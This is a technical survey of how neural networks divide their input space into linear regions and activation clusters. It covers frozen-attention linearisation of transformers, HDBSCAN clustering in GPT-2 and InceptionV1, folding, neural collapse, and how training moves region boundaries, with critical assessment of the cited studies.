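An attention layer gives each token a query, W_Q·x, a key, W_K·x, and a value, W_V·x. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1:

π_ij = e^(score_ij) / (e^(score_i1) + e^(score_i2) + …)

Token i then receives the weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix W_O. The scores are products of activations, and the softmax exponentiates them, so the layer is not piecewise affine.

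The softmax makes the same kind of soft choice as Swish, but between tokens. In the zero-temperature limit, the choice becomes hard, and all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) proves that attention is then equivalent to a power Voronoi diagram, a division of space into flat-sided cells around weighted centres, so there are linear regions again. With N tokens and H heads (attention units that run in parallel), there are N^H ways to choose one token per head. The paper shows that over L layers of width d, the maximum number of regions grows as N^(min(H, d−1)·L). Actual models use the soft version, so the result is informative only about heads that put nearly all their weight on one token. The paper also leaves out the effects of standard normalisation.

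Attention is exactly linear if the model receives only one token. That token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever the score, and the layer adds W_O·W_V·x to the residual stream. Ma and Wolfinger use this to prove that a one-token transformer with piecewise-linear units and no normalisation is piecewise linear. For longer texts, they treat the influence of other tokens as a displacement between regions, and they describe the softmax as difficult to approximate with piecewise-linear operations.

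### Freezing attention and normalisation

Another way to recover the regions is to choose one input and hold the troublesome quantities constant. Run the input through a transformer with ReLU units, and record every attention weight π_ij and every normalisation divisor r_i. Then build a second model that uses these recorded numbers whatever its input. An attention layer with one head becomes

x_i → x_i + π_i1·W_O·W_V·x_1/r_1 + π_i2·W_O·W_V·x_2/r_2 + …

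which is linear in the activations of all the tokens together. More heads add more terms of the same kind. An MLP layer becomes

x_i → x_i + W2·ReLU(W1·x_i/r_i + b1) + b2

and inside a region with activation pattern D this is

(I + W2·D·W1/r_i)·x_i + W2·D·b1 + b2

Composing piecewise affine functions gives another piecewise affine function, so the whole frozen model is piecewise affine. It gives exactly the original model's output on the recorded input. A different input gives different attention weights and divisors, and so a different frozen model with its own regions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used a similar step to analyse small transformers with only attention layers.

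Freezing the attention pattern hides any effect that comes from changing where the model attends. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens with values 1 and 0, and a step of size t along some concept direction raises the first token's score by 4t relative to the second's. The head's output is then sigmoid(4t), which rises from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.88 at t = 0.5. In the frozen model, the output stays at 0.5 for every t, so a direction that acts only by redirecting attention appears to do nothing. Freezing the normalisation divisors has a similar but milder effect, because it hides how strengthening one feature weakens all the others.

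### A linear map for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends freezing to current language models. Swish, gating, normalisation and attention can all be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Golden runs a prompt through the model, fixes every A(x) at its value for that prompt, and uses automatic differentiation to compute the Jacobian of the resulting linear map. The result, which he calls the detached Jacobian, is one matrix per input token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Multiplying each token's input vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. The method requires linear layers without bias terms, as in many open models.

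For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−3 in 16-bit arithmetic, across several model families. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the later version of the paper, reports an error below 10^−13 in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

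These tiny errors confirm that the method works as intended, but they are not evidence that the model behaves linearly, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/(x · x) sends x exactly to y. The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one point, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output changes nearby. For the function ReLU(x) · x at x = 3, freezing the gate gives the map 3x, which correctly produces 9. At x = 3.1, the same map gives 9.3, but the true output is 9.61. The ordinary slope at x = 3 is 6, which predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6 at x = 3.1, but multiplying that slope by the input 3 gives 18 instead of 9. In a ReLU network without biases, a single matrix both reproduces the output and predicts its changes throughout a linear region.

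Golden calls the map "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear, and writes that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance from the input. He considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always drawn from a fixed list of token vectors. This argument is reasonable for explaining a prediction, but it doesn't cover adding a concept direction to an activation, which usually moves the activation to a point that no text produced.

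The matrices may still be informative about a single prediction. Across 100 short phrases, they were close to rank one for the first token, and their main directions often corresponded to readable words. For the Marin prompt, these included "bridge" and "highway". Golden also computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed its output into the processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper presents three such examples as pilot results, but they are weak evidence that a matrix holds beyond the input it was computed from. A matrix of nearly rank one pushes every input along almost the same line, so the intervention may have worked much like adding a fixed vector.

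### On/off routing in GPT-2 Small

The mathematics doesn't settle whether trained smooth units act like switches in practice. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied this in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 3,072 GELU units each, using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He fitted the best single affine map to each MLP layer and used the size of the map's error on a token to measure how nonlinearly the layer treated that token. He counted a unit as on if its output exceeded 0.1.

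In the last layer he found seven units that were on for most tokens and one, number 2123, that was usually off. The number of the seven that were on tracked the behaviour of the whole layer:

| Default units on | Share of tokens | Unit 2123 on | Average size of layer output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
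| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the last column shows that removing the layer harmed prediction four times as much when all seven units were off as when all were on. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern. None of 1,000 random selections of units with roughly similar firing rates produced as large a swing in the eighth unit's firing rate.

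Balogh describes this as binary routing, in which units switch tokens between nearly linear and strongly nonlinear processing. He tested this directly by using eight units to predict whether a token was among the 25% that the layer processed most nonlinearly. On/off values gave 79.2% accuracy and the full numerical values gave 78.8%, so he concludes that rounding to on or off loses essentially nothing. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so these units carried little information about the decision in either form. Rounding did lose information when predicting the size of the layer's output, where on/off values explained 22% of the variance and the full values explained 36%.

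The pattern also doesn't show that these units do the routing. Setting unit 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh calls the unit diagnostic rather than causal. The 43.3% figure comes from removing the whole layer.

His check on the choice of threshold suggests that many units do not act like switches. The default units were on for an average of 74.5% of tokens at a threshold of 0.1, but only 23.4% at a threshold of 1.0, so on average their outputs were between 0.1 and 1.0 for about half of all tokens. GELU's slope rises from about 0.64 to 1.11 over that range, so two tokens with the same on/off pattern can have noticeably different local maps.

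Balogh found this arrangement of default and exception units in only some layers, and it did not carry over cleanly to GPT-2 Medium and Large. This failure is not very informative, because Balogh tested the same unit numbers in the larger models, where they refer to unrelated units. A wider search might find other units that play the same role. Balogh also suggests that sharp switching may result from the small model's limited width. He did not test gated models, so the evidence doesn't cover the design that most current language models use.

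### Exact, approximate and pointwise linearity

The term "locally linear" can therefore mean very different things. In a ReLU network, or a frozen ReLU transformer, the local Jacobian predicts every change in the output exactly until a unit switches. In an ordinary language model, it predicts small changes approximately, and the error usually grows with distance. For example, the ordinary slope of ReLU(x) · x at x = 3 underestimates the change in output by 1.6% for a step of 0.1, 14% for a step of 1, and 33% for a step of 3. A detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one input but isn't guaranteed to predict how the output changes when the input does.

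Real language models respond only approximately linearly to the interventions that researchers make on them. A claim of approximate linearity must specify a starting activation, a direction, a distance and an acceptable error. The polytope view's groups of regions with similar maps then become neighbourhoods in which the ordinary Jacobian changes little. Such a neighbourhood is not necessarily a stable region, where the output barely changes, because a model can respond both strongly and linearly to a step.

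## Activation clusters and why they form

Black and colleagues looked for groups of similar regions by clustering activations instead of comparing Jacobians. They ran images or text through a network, recorded the activations at one layer, and used a clustering algorithm to group nearby activations. Each group is an activation cluster. This definition doesn't use the weights or the output, so the network may or may not process the members of a cluster in similar ways.

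### How HDBSCAN finds a cluster

Their algorithm, HDBSCAN, searches for dense patches of points separated by emptier space. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can label a point as noise instead of assigning it to a cluster.

The first step measures how crowded the surroundings of each point are. A point's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the researcher chooses k. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance between two points a and b with

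max(core(a), core(b), distance(a, b))

This pushes isolated points away from everything else. Next, the algorithm links every pair of points whose new distance is within some threshold, then gradually lowers the threshold so that the groups break apart. When a group splits, the two pieces count as new clusters if each has at least a minimum number of points. Otherwise, the smaller piece counts as stray points leaving the cluster.

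The result is a tree of clusters. In the last step, HDBSCAN scores each cluster's persistence by adding up, over all points in the cluster, 1/(the threshold at which the point leaves the cluster) minus 1/(the threshold at which the cluster appeared). It then reports the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score.

With k = 2 and a minimum size of 3, HDBSCAN finds two clusters among seven points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, and labels the point at 30 as noise. That point has a new distance of 19 from its nearest neighbours, so it leaves first as the threshold falls. Below a threshold of 8, the other six points split into two groups of three, which dissolve below 2. Each group scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 1.125, for a total of 2.25. This is higher than the undivided group's score of 6 × 1/8 + 1/19 = 0.80, so HDBSCAN selects the two smaller groups.

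These clusters can have any shape. A long chain of closely spaced points counts as one cluster, so two members of a cluster can be far apart.

### What the clusters contained

Black and colleagues clustered the outputs of one branch of a middle layer in InceptionV1, taken at a single position in the image. Some of the clusters corresponded to specific kinds of animals. For GPT-2 Small, they used text from the Pile, a large public collection, and clustered each token's pre-activations in one MLP layer. Some of these clusters corresponded to DNA sequences and, in later layers, to particular emotional states.

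They then clustered activation patterns instead of activations. GPT-2's units are smooth, so the researchers counted a unit as on if its sum was above a threshold. They measured the difference between two patterns as the number of units whose state differs (the Hamming distance). One cluster in early layers grouped "http" with "https", and another in later layers grouped different expressions for the patients in medical trials. Patterns covering the last three layers (9,216 units) produced a cluster of references to figures and tables in scientific papers. Patterns that started a layer or two earlier produced clusters of decimal points and of spans of time.

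Black and colleagues report that most clusters were monosemantic. They judged this by looking at examples and naming what the examples had in common, and they give no percentage, blind ratings or comparison with an untrained network. They offer some names tentatively, describing one cluster as words followed by commas and then suggesting "conjunctive pronouns" with a question mark. In a cluster from GPT-2's first layer, three examples come from the same stretch of film dialogue, so those tokens may be close together only because they share a document.

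The result is also weak evidence for regions over directions. Black and colleagues argue that a network is roughly smooth, so it transforms nearby activations similarly. They therefore expect any algorithm that groups nearby points to find monosemantic clusters. The linear representation hypothesis predicts these clusters too, because activations with the same features at similar strengths lie close together.

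Clustering is also limited because it gives each activation only one label, as the researchers acknowledge. They compare clustering to a list of feature directions of which only one can be active at a time. If ten features can be on or off independently, a full description needs up to 1,024 clusters. Each feature is then present in 512 of them, and the list of clusters does not show what those 512 have in common.

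### Why on/off patterns keep so much information

Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that clustering still worked after they discarded the size of every unit's pre-activation. It works because the pattern of which units are on and off still confines the activation to one region, which is a small part of the space when there are thousands of units.

Biases make it possible to recover magnitudes from the activation pattern. Suppose ten units receive the same quantity, and their biases are set so that they switch on when it passes 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A value of 6.4 turns on the first six, so the pattern gives the value to within 1. The Hamming distance between two such patterns is also roughly the difference between the two values.

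Without biases, the pattern depends on the activation's direction but not its length. A randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin separates two activations with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. With 3,072 random units, the patterns of two activations 30° apart would differ in about 512 places, give or take 21, so the number of differences (the Hamming distance) would give the angle to within about 1.2°. Trained units are less evenly spread than random ones, but the example shows that the pattern in a wide layer can preserve most of the information about direction without the exact values. In GPT-2, normalisation has already removed most of the information about length.

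In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, eight years before the polytope paper, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) measured how much information activation patterns retain. They trained a network with three hidden layers of ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and recorded which of the 1,000 units in the last hidden layer were on for each of 10,000 test images. A two-dimensional plot of the patterns showed ten separate clusters, one for each digit. The same layer of an untrained network showed no structure. Some misclassified images, such as a 4 that the trained network took for a 9, had patterns in the wrong digit's cluster.

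Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the numerical test is more convincing. Srivastava and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar patterns. This method made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

Discarding the activation values increased errors more on harder images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Srivastava and colleagues used networks in which units compete in small groups, and the pattern records which unit wins in each group. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classification had an error rate of 11.4% with patterns and 9.6% with activations. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 43.6% and 37.5%. The patterns therefore keep most, but not all, of the information about the class.

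He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found much the same in five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Nearest-neighbour classification on the patterns was between 98.6% and 99.5% accurate. K-means clustering, which He and colleagues adapted for classification, reached at least 98% in four networks but only 70% in the fifth, a DenseNet. Patterns from the same class can evidently be close neighbours without forming one compact group.

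All these tests used the labels that the networks had learned to predict. Ten digit clusters near the output of a digit classifier are weaker evidence than a cluster of emotional states in GPT-2, because nobody trained GPT-2 to label emotions. However, the GPT-2 clusters have no accuracy score.

### A cluster is not a linear region

Two inputs usually share a linear region only if every later unit is in the same state for both, whereas members of an activation cluster only have to be connected through densely packed points. The terms are easy to confuse because some researchers use "cluster" for the inputs in one region. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, group inputs that have the same activation pattern. The network is exactly affine on each of these groups, but not necessarily on an HDBSCAN cluster.

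Real examples rarely share a linear region. He et al. define a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, for n examples that fall into m regions. It is 0 if every example has its own region and close to 1 if they all share one. The ratio was near zero in almost all their trained networks. Sattelberg et al. also report that fewer than 1% of MNIST images shared a region with another image, even in simple networks. If each cluster were a single region, nearly every cluster would contain only one image.

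Regions vary in size across the input space. When He and colleagues fed random points to networks trained on MNIST, each with a single hidden layer of 40 to 60 units, the redundancy ratio rose above 0.8, meaning that most of the random points shared a region with others, whereas real digits did not. The regions around the data were smaller, and He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks these regions but leaves distant ones largely unchanged.

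McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets of three types. Each layer's MLP has 256 ReLU units without biases, so it divides its 64-dimensional input space exactly into flat-sided cones. Across 220,738 samples, McCann found 67,313 distinct activation patterns in the first MLP and 145,834 in the second. The redundancy ratios are therefore 70% and 34%, higher than for images, probably because the model has only nine meaningful tokens and each count covers one layer.

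Even so, the patterns far outnumber any useful set of clusters. Dividing these samples into 50 clusters would put an average of at least 1,346 of the first layer's patterns and 2,917 of the second's in each cluster. Patterns covering both layers would distinguish at least as many regions as the second layer's patterns alone.

### Testing whether a network is nearly linear over a cluster

The defensible claim is that a cluster spans many regions whose affine maps are similar. A direct test would fit one affine map to the network's behaviour over a cluster and compare its error with that of one map fitted to all the data. For a cluster with activations x and downstream outputs f(x), the relevant quantity is

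unexplained share = Σ |f(x) − Ax − b|² / Σ |f(x) − f̄|²

where f̄ is the average output in the cluster and both sums run over its members. A value of 0 means the affine map is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average.

The division matters because any continuous function varies little over a small enough area, so the raw error will be small even where the function isn't linear. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) and the data in a cluster are spread evenly between −δ and δ. The best straight line has a slope of 1/2, and its raw error shrinks with δ, but it always leaves 20% of the variance unexplained.

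The fit also needs to be tested on new data. GPT-2 Small has 768-dimensional activations in its residual stream, so an affine map has 769 adjustable parameters for each output and can generally fit 769 points perfectly. Most clusters will have fewer points than that. The last control is to repeat the test on groups of the same size and spread, chosen without regard to the clusters. If affine maps fit those groups equally well, the network is smooth at that scale and the clusters don't improve the fit.

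Several experiments described here come close to this test, but none carries out all of it. Sattelberg and colleagues computed the exact affine map that each of four networks applies to each MNIST image. They clustered these maps separately for each of the ten digit scores, then replaced each image's map with the centre of the nearest cluster. This table gives the accuracy for different numbers of clusters per score.

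| Network | 1 map | 10 maps | 100 maps | 10,000 maps | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 86.8% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Small convolutional | 67.7% | 86.4% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 93.8% | 98.9% |

In Inception-v3, using a single averaged map per score is no better than guessing, but using ten is nearly as good as using the full network. The local maps must therefore have a lot in common. But Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the maps, not the activations, so the result doesn't show that images with nearby activations have similar maps. The procedure also favors the averaged maps, because it uses an image's exact map to find the nearest cluster. If the map for a "3" looks different from the map for an "8", the choice of cluster may already reveal much of the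 answer.

Other evidence comes from *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022), which draws a straight line between two inputs and adds up the gap between the network's output along it and a straight interpolation between the outputs at its ends. This total is called the absolute deviation. In image classifiers trained with 20% of the labels wrong, the number of regions along such lines kept growing as the networks got wider, while the absolute deviation rose and then fell, roughly following the test error. The widest networks thus had more regions but a straighter output, which is possible only if many neighbouring regions have similar maps. Comparing the absolute deviation along paths within clusters with that along equally long paths between clusters would test the polytope view.

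*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) checked 46 Jacobians of transformer layers in language models. When the researchers changed a layer's input by less than a tenth of a chosen vector, the Jacobian predicted the layer's response with an error of about 5%. This is evidence that layers are nearly linear around a single activation. But the Jacobians at two activations in the same cluster can still differ, even if each is accurate near its own activation.

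Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted maps over neighbourhoods, which is closer to what the claim requires. For a given activation, he found its nearest neighbours, fitted a linear map from their activations in one layer to those in the next, and applied it to the original activation. The average relative error was 0.41, compared with 0.43 for small nonlinear networks used in place of the linear maps. Curvature is therefore probably not the main source of the error, although the nonlinear networks did slightly better where the linear maps did worst (0.57 against 0.62). Both kinds of map took only the token's own activation as input, so neither could account for what attention brings in from other tokens. Yoo did not compare them with a single map fitted to all the data, so the results don't show how much the neighbourhoods helped.

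### REALM's regimes

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) build a predictor from merged regions. They train a large network, then train a student network with one wide layer of ReLU units to imitate it. They cluster the student's activation patterns into a modest number of groups, called regimes, and fit a linear model in each. Each regime is a union of activation regions, because inputs with the same pattern always fall in the same regime. The predictor mixes the regimes' linear models, usually with nearly all the weight on one or a few.

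The table compares REALM with a single linear model for all the data and with the student network. Performance on the first two datasets is measured by root-mean-square error, where lower is better. The third is measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks an example that belongs to a class above one that doesn't, where 1 is perfect.

| Prediction task | One linear model | REALM | Student network | Share of the gap that REALM closes |
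|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 54% |
| California house prices | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 73% |
| Forest cover type | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 48% |

REALM used 150 regimes for the house prices and 30 for the forest data. Merging regions into regimes preserves a good part of what the student network adds to a linear model, but far from all of it.

Cheng and colleagues take this performance as evidence that the student is approximately affine within each regime. The evidence is indirect because they fitted the linear models mostly to the true answers rather than the student's outputs. A linear model could predict house prices well in a regime where the student is quite nonlinear. They ran one of the necessary controls by replacing each regime's linear model with a constant. Performance fell on all six datasets, so the linear models do contribute to it. A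 comparison with the same number of groups formed from the raw inputs would show whether the activation patterns matter too.

On the bike data, the error was lowest with 10 regimes and rose as Cheng and colleagues added more, because each linear model then had fewer examples to learn from. The best number of regimes therefore depends partly on the amount of data, so we can't treat it as a count of the network's own units of meaning.

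For handwritten digits, regimes separated writing styles, such as slanted and upright 1s. For small photographs, several regimes grouped dogs by pose and trucks by the direction they faced. One regime contained mainly white dogs on blue backgrounds and bluish trucks. Whether it is "monosemantic" depends on whether the images are compared by colour, which gives it a single meaning, or by object, which gives it two unrelated ones.

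### Clumps already in the data

The simplest explanation for clusters is that the inputs are unevenly spread to begin with. A language model gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, apart from any position information, so even an untrained model with random word vectors would produce a tight clump for each word.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured how far these clumps persist through the layers. The researchers took samples in which each word occurred m times and calculated the fraction of each activation's m − 1 nearest neighbours that came from the same word. This fraction would be 1 if each word formed a separate clump, and it stayed close to 1 through the early and middle layers. In the last layers it fell to around 0.2–0.4 for samples with a varied vocabulary, still far above the value expected without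 clustering.

Many clusters in a language model's early layers therefore correspond to single words, which fits the token-specific clusters that Black and colleagues found. These clusters show that the layer has preserved a distinction in its input. Srivastava and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect in images, where the first hidden layer of an untrained network had some structure. The last hidden layer had none, so the ten digit clusters that appear there after training need another explanation.

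### Folding

A classifier's last hidden layer must arrange the data so that flat boundaries can separate the classes. An affine map can't help with this, because it sends straight lines to straight lines. Keup and Helias (2022) argue in *Origami in N dimensions* that ReLU layers make the classes separable mainly by folding the data into dimensions it did not previously occupy.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with class A between −1 and 1 and class B on both sides of it. No single threshold separates them. Two units, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), map 2 to (2, 0), −2 to (0, 2) and 0 to the origin. The line becomes a right angle with class A at the corner, and the straight boundary h1 + h2 = 1 separates the two classes. In two dimensions, Keup and Helias show three units separating a disc from a surrounding ring, with all of the disc and 96.8% of the ring on the correct side.

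Folding explains why classes become separable, but some clusters form only when a later unit compresses the folded activations. In the one-dimensional example, folding puts the two halves of class B on different arms of the angle. They become one group only if a later unit, such as ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), sends both 2 and −2 to the same value. That unit also sends all of class A to 0.

Keup and Helias tested their account on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units that classified poker hands. They predicted that a unit making a useful fold would have sums near zero for one class and sums mostly well above or well below zero for another. Many units developed this two-peaked response during training, and untrained units did not have it. Switching off ten strongly two-peaked units reduced accuracy considerably, while switching off ten others had little effect. They also predicted that the hyperplanes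 of folding units would meet the data at intermediate angles. This was true of folding units, but it was also true of the other units, so the angles did not distinguish them.

The experiment is small, and Keup and Helias acknowledge that the discrete card values themselves produce several peaks. If they are right, though, some neurons respond to mixtures of classes because folding requires it, rather than because the network has too few dimensions. Black and colleagues also cite folding as a reason to expect more region boundaries between classes.

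### Sending inputs that need the same treatment to the same place

Black and colleagues suggest a more general reason for compression, which they call representational convergence. If a network needs to process two inputs in the same way, it can move them to nearby regions, where the later layers apply similar maps. For example, two photographs of cats may have very different pixels but end up close together. The opposite process, representational divergence, moves similar inputs apart when they need different outputs.

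They offer this as a way to describe networks and did not test it directly. Some other results are consistent with it. Srivastava and colleagues counted how often a unit's on/off state for an image changed between consecutive passes through the training data. At first it changed for about 20% of images on average, but this soon fell below 5%. The set of units that are on for each image seems to settle early, and the rest of training adjusts the weights of those units.

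Near the end of a language model, how an activation should be processed depends mostly on which token should come next, so late clusters should group tokens by what follows them. This fits the GPT-2 cluster of words followed by commas, which is hard to interpret as a concept. It also fits the fall in the share of same-word neighbours in the last layers, because one word can precede many others. Comparing the model's predictions within and between clusters would be an easy test. If this explanation holds, calling a late cluster "monosemantic" may often mean that its tokens have similar continuations, which readers would miss if they looked only at the highlighted token.

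### Neural collapse

Clustering is most extreme when researchers keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied this in three kinds of network on seven image datasets (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, 2020). In the last hidden layer, the variation within each class shrank towards zero relative to the variation between classes, so each class approached a single point. The class averages also spread out as evenly as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes that is −0.11, or an angle of about 96°.

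Collapse is a well-documented cause of clusters, but it gives the polytope view little support. No hidden units come after the last hidden layer, so the map from its activations to the class scores has only one linear region, and clusters form there with no region boundaries between them. Full collapse would also make the affine test meaningless, because a cluster that has shrunk to a point has no variation to explain. Collapse also follows the training labels, so on its own it would erase distinctions within a class, such as the writing styles that REALM's regimes separated.

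Digit clusters seem to form without this extra training. Srivastava and colleagues stopped training when the error on validation images no longer improved, and their ten clusters were already clear.

Language models are unlikely to collapse completely. They have more possible next tokens than dimensions, the tokens differ enormously in frequency, and the same context can have several correct continuations. Training also usually stops long before the model predicts every token correctly. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) nevertheless found that small language models moved closer to collapse as their size increased, and that models closer to collapse tended to predict new text better. They treated each next token as a class, so the tendency they measured would pull together contexts with the same next token, even if those contexts differ in meaning.

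## Where the boundaries lie: switching units and sudden changes in output

If groups of similar inputs are a network's units of meaning, region boundaries should be sparser within a group than between groups. Black and colleagues tested this prediction on InceptionV1, using image classes as the groups.

### Boundary density within and between classes

For two activations, they counted the units that were on for one and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the activations:

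boundary density = units in different states / distance

The number of boundaries crossed needs to be divided by the length of the path because images of different classes tend to produce activations further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries even if the boundaries are evenly spread.

In the trained network, boundary density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, gave t = −14.7 with about 1,873 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 4 × 10^−46). An untrained network showed no such difference.

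That tiny p-value means the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference is small, as Black and colleagues say. If the two groups of pairs have similar bell-shaped spreads, the test figures imply a gap between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation, depending on the group sizes. A random same-class pair would then have a lower boundary density than a random different-class pair about 60–68% of the time, compared with 50% if class made no difference. Boundary density is therefore a poor guide to whether two particular images belong to the same class.

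Dividing by distance may also not fully remove its effect. Suppose all activations have the same length, and all boundaries pass through the origin at evenly spread angles. The number of units that switch is then proportional to the angle between two activations, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly. Pairs 90° apart would have a boundary density 6% higher than pairs 60° apart, even though the boundaries have nothing to do with meaning. InceptionV1's boundaries don't all pass through the origin, so this only indicates how large the distortion could be. The untrained network doesn't rule out this distortion, because without training there is little reason for same-class images to be closer together. Comparing same-class and different-class pairs at equal distances would rule it out.

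The difference was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues expected this because early layers represent lines and curves, which two pictures of dogs need not share, while later layers represent fur and faces. But later layers also move the classes further apart, so the distortion from distance would probably grow too.

Black and colleagues also measured density along curved paths between the activations of two images, by sampling random points around each position. In one early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed several times, but they describe the trend as relatively weak. When they averaged the density over 200 paths, early layers had a bump in the middle, but in later layers the density fell and the curve flattened. The bump is clearest in the layers where class made the least difference to the density between pairs.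 They think it appears because the path leaves the area where typical activations lie, which is a different explanation from the path crossing a boundary between two meanings.

### How training moves the boundaries

Hanin and Rolnick found that training changes the number of regions very little, but it can still move them. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the boundaries near individual images throughout training. Around each image they usually chose 25 random, mutually perpendicular directions and took a small step both ways along each, which gave 50 points. They passed these points through the network and counted the units in each layer that were on for some points and off for others, because the boundary of such a unit cuts through the neighbourhood. They call this count the local complexity. It is reliable only for small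 neighbourhoods, because each layer distorts the shape the points form.

In a ReLU network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps, local complexity fell at first, then rose as the network learned to fit its training data. It fell again after about 10,000 steps, long after the network had fitted the data.

This last fall also occurred around random points, so the boundaries had not just moved into the empty space around the images. To find them, Humayun and colleagues computed every boundary exactly on a flat slice through three training images. Many had gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, leaving large regions around the images. The researchers call this movement region migration.

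At about the same time, the network became harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. A larger image classifier, ResNet-18, also began to resist such examples after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary images. Humayun and colleagues describe this as a form of grokking, in which a network improves on new or altered inputs long after it has fitted its training data. They saw the same late fall in local complexity in transformers with smooth GELU units, including a 12-layer model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare.

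Boundaries gather where the class changes because a piecewise affine function can bend only at region boundaries. If its output is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, it has to bend near where the class changes. This does not explain why the boundaries move so late, and Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of the timing.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes region migration to massive activations, which are coordinates with unusually large values. It reports the connection in Pythia 160M (a language model), a small GPT, ResNet-18 and two vision transformers. Massive activations can appear as early as the first layer and persist through the residual stream. One plausible mechanism is that a huge, steady coordinate pushes many units' sums far from zero, so small changes in the input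 no longer switch them.

Region migration doesn't happen in every network. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sums using statistics from a batch of examples, tends to place boundaries close to the training data. Humayun and colleagues found that adding it to two kinds of image classifier removed or greatly delayed the gain in robustness. Local complexity never stopped rising in a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset.

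Black and colleagues used a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, which the original lacked. The small class difference they found may therefore understate how strongly boundaries gather between classes in networks without batch normalisation.

In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023) measured how much a network's internal representation expands or shrinks small areas of its input space. In very wide networks with random weights, this expansion follows a highly symmetric pattern. Networks trained to classify expand the areas along their decision boundaries, so a small step there moves the representation further. This expansion is a smooth counterpart to the gathering of boundaries where units switch, and it reflects the size of the network's response, which a count of those boundaries leaves out.

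### Fewer boundaries and smaller slopes

A function with few boundaries can still be steep, since an affine map has no boundaries and can have any slope. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, worked out how boundary sparsity and flatness are related. They also use the term "local complexity", but define it as an average density instead of a count.

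The definition of local complexity adds random noise to every unit's bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly and makes the measure less sensitive to their exact positions. The boundary density at an input x is the expected amount of boundary inside a tiny ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. (In two dimensions, this is the length of boundary per unit of area.) The local complexity is the average of this density over the data.

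They prove that this is approximately

Σ average of |∇zᵢ(x)| · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))

where the sum runs over the units and the average over the data and the noise. Here zᵢ(x) is unit i's weighted sum before its bias, and |∇zᵢ(x)| is how steeply that sum changes with the input. The bell curve ρᵢ describes the noisy threshold at which the unit switches. The formula counts a unit only at inputs where it can affect the output.

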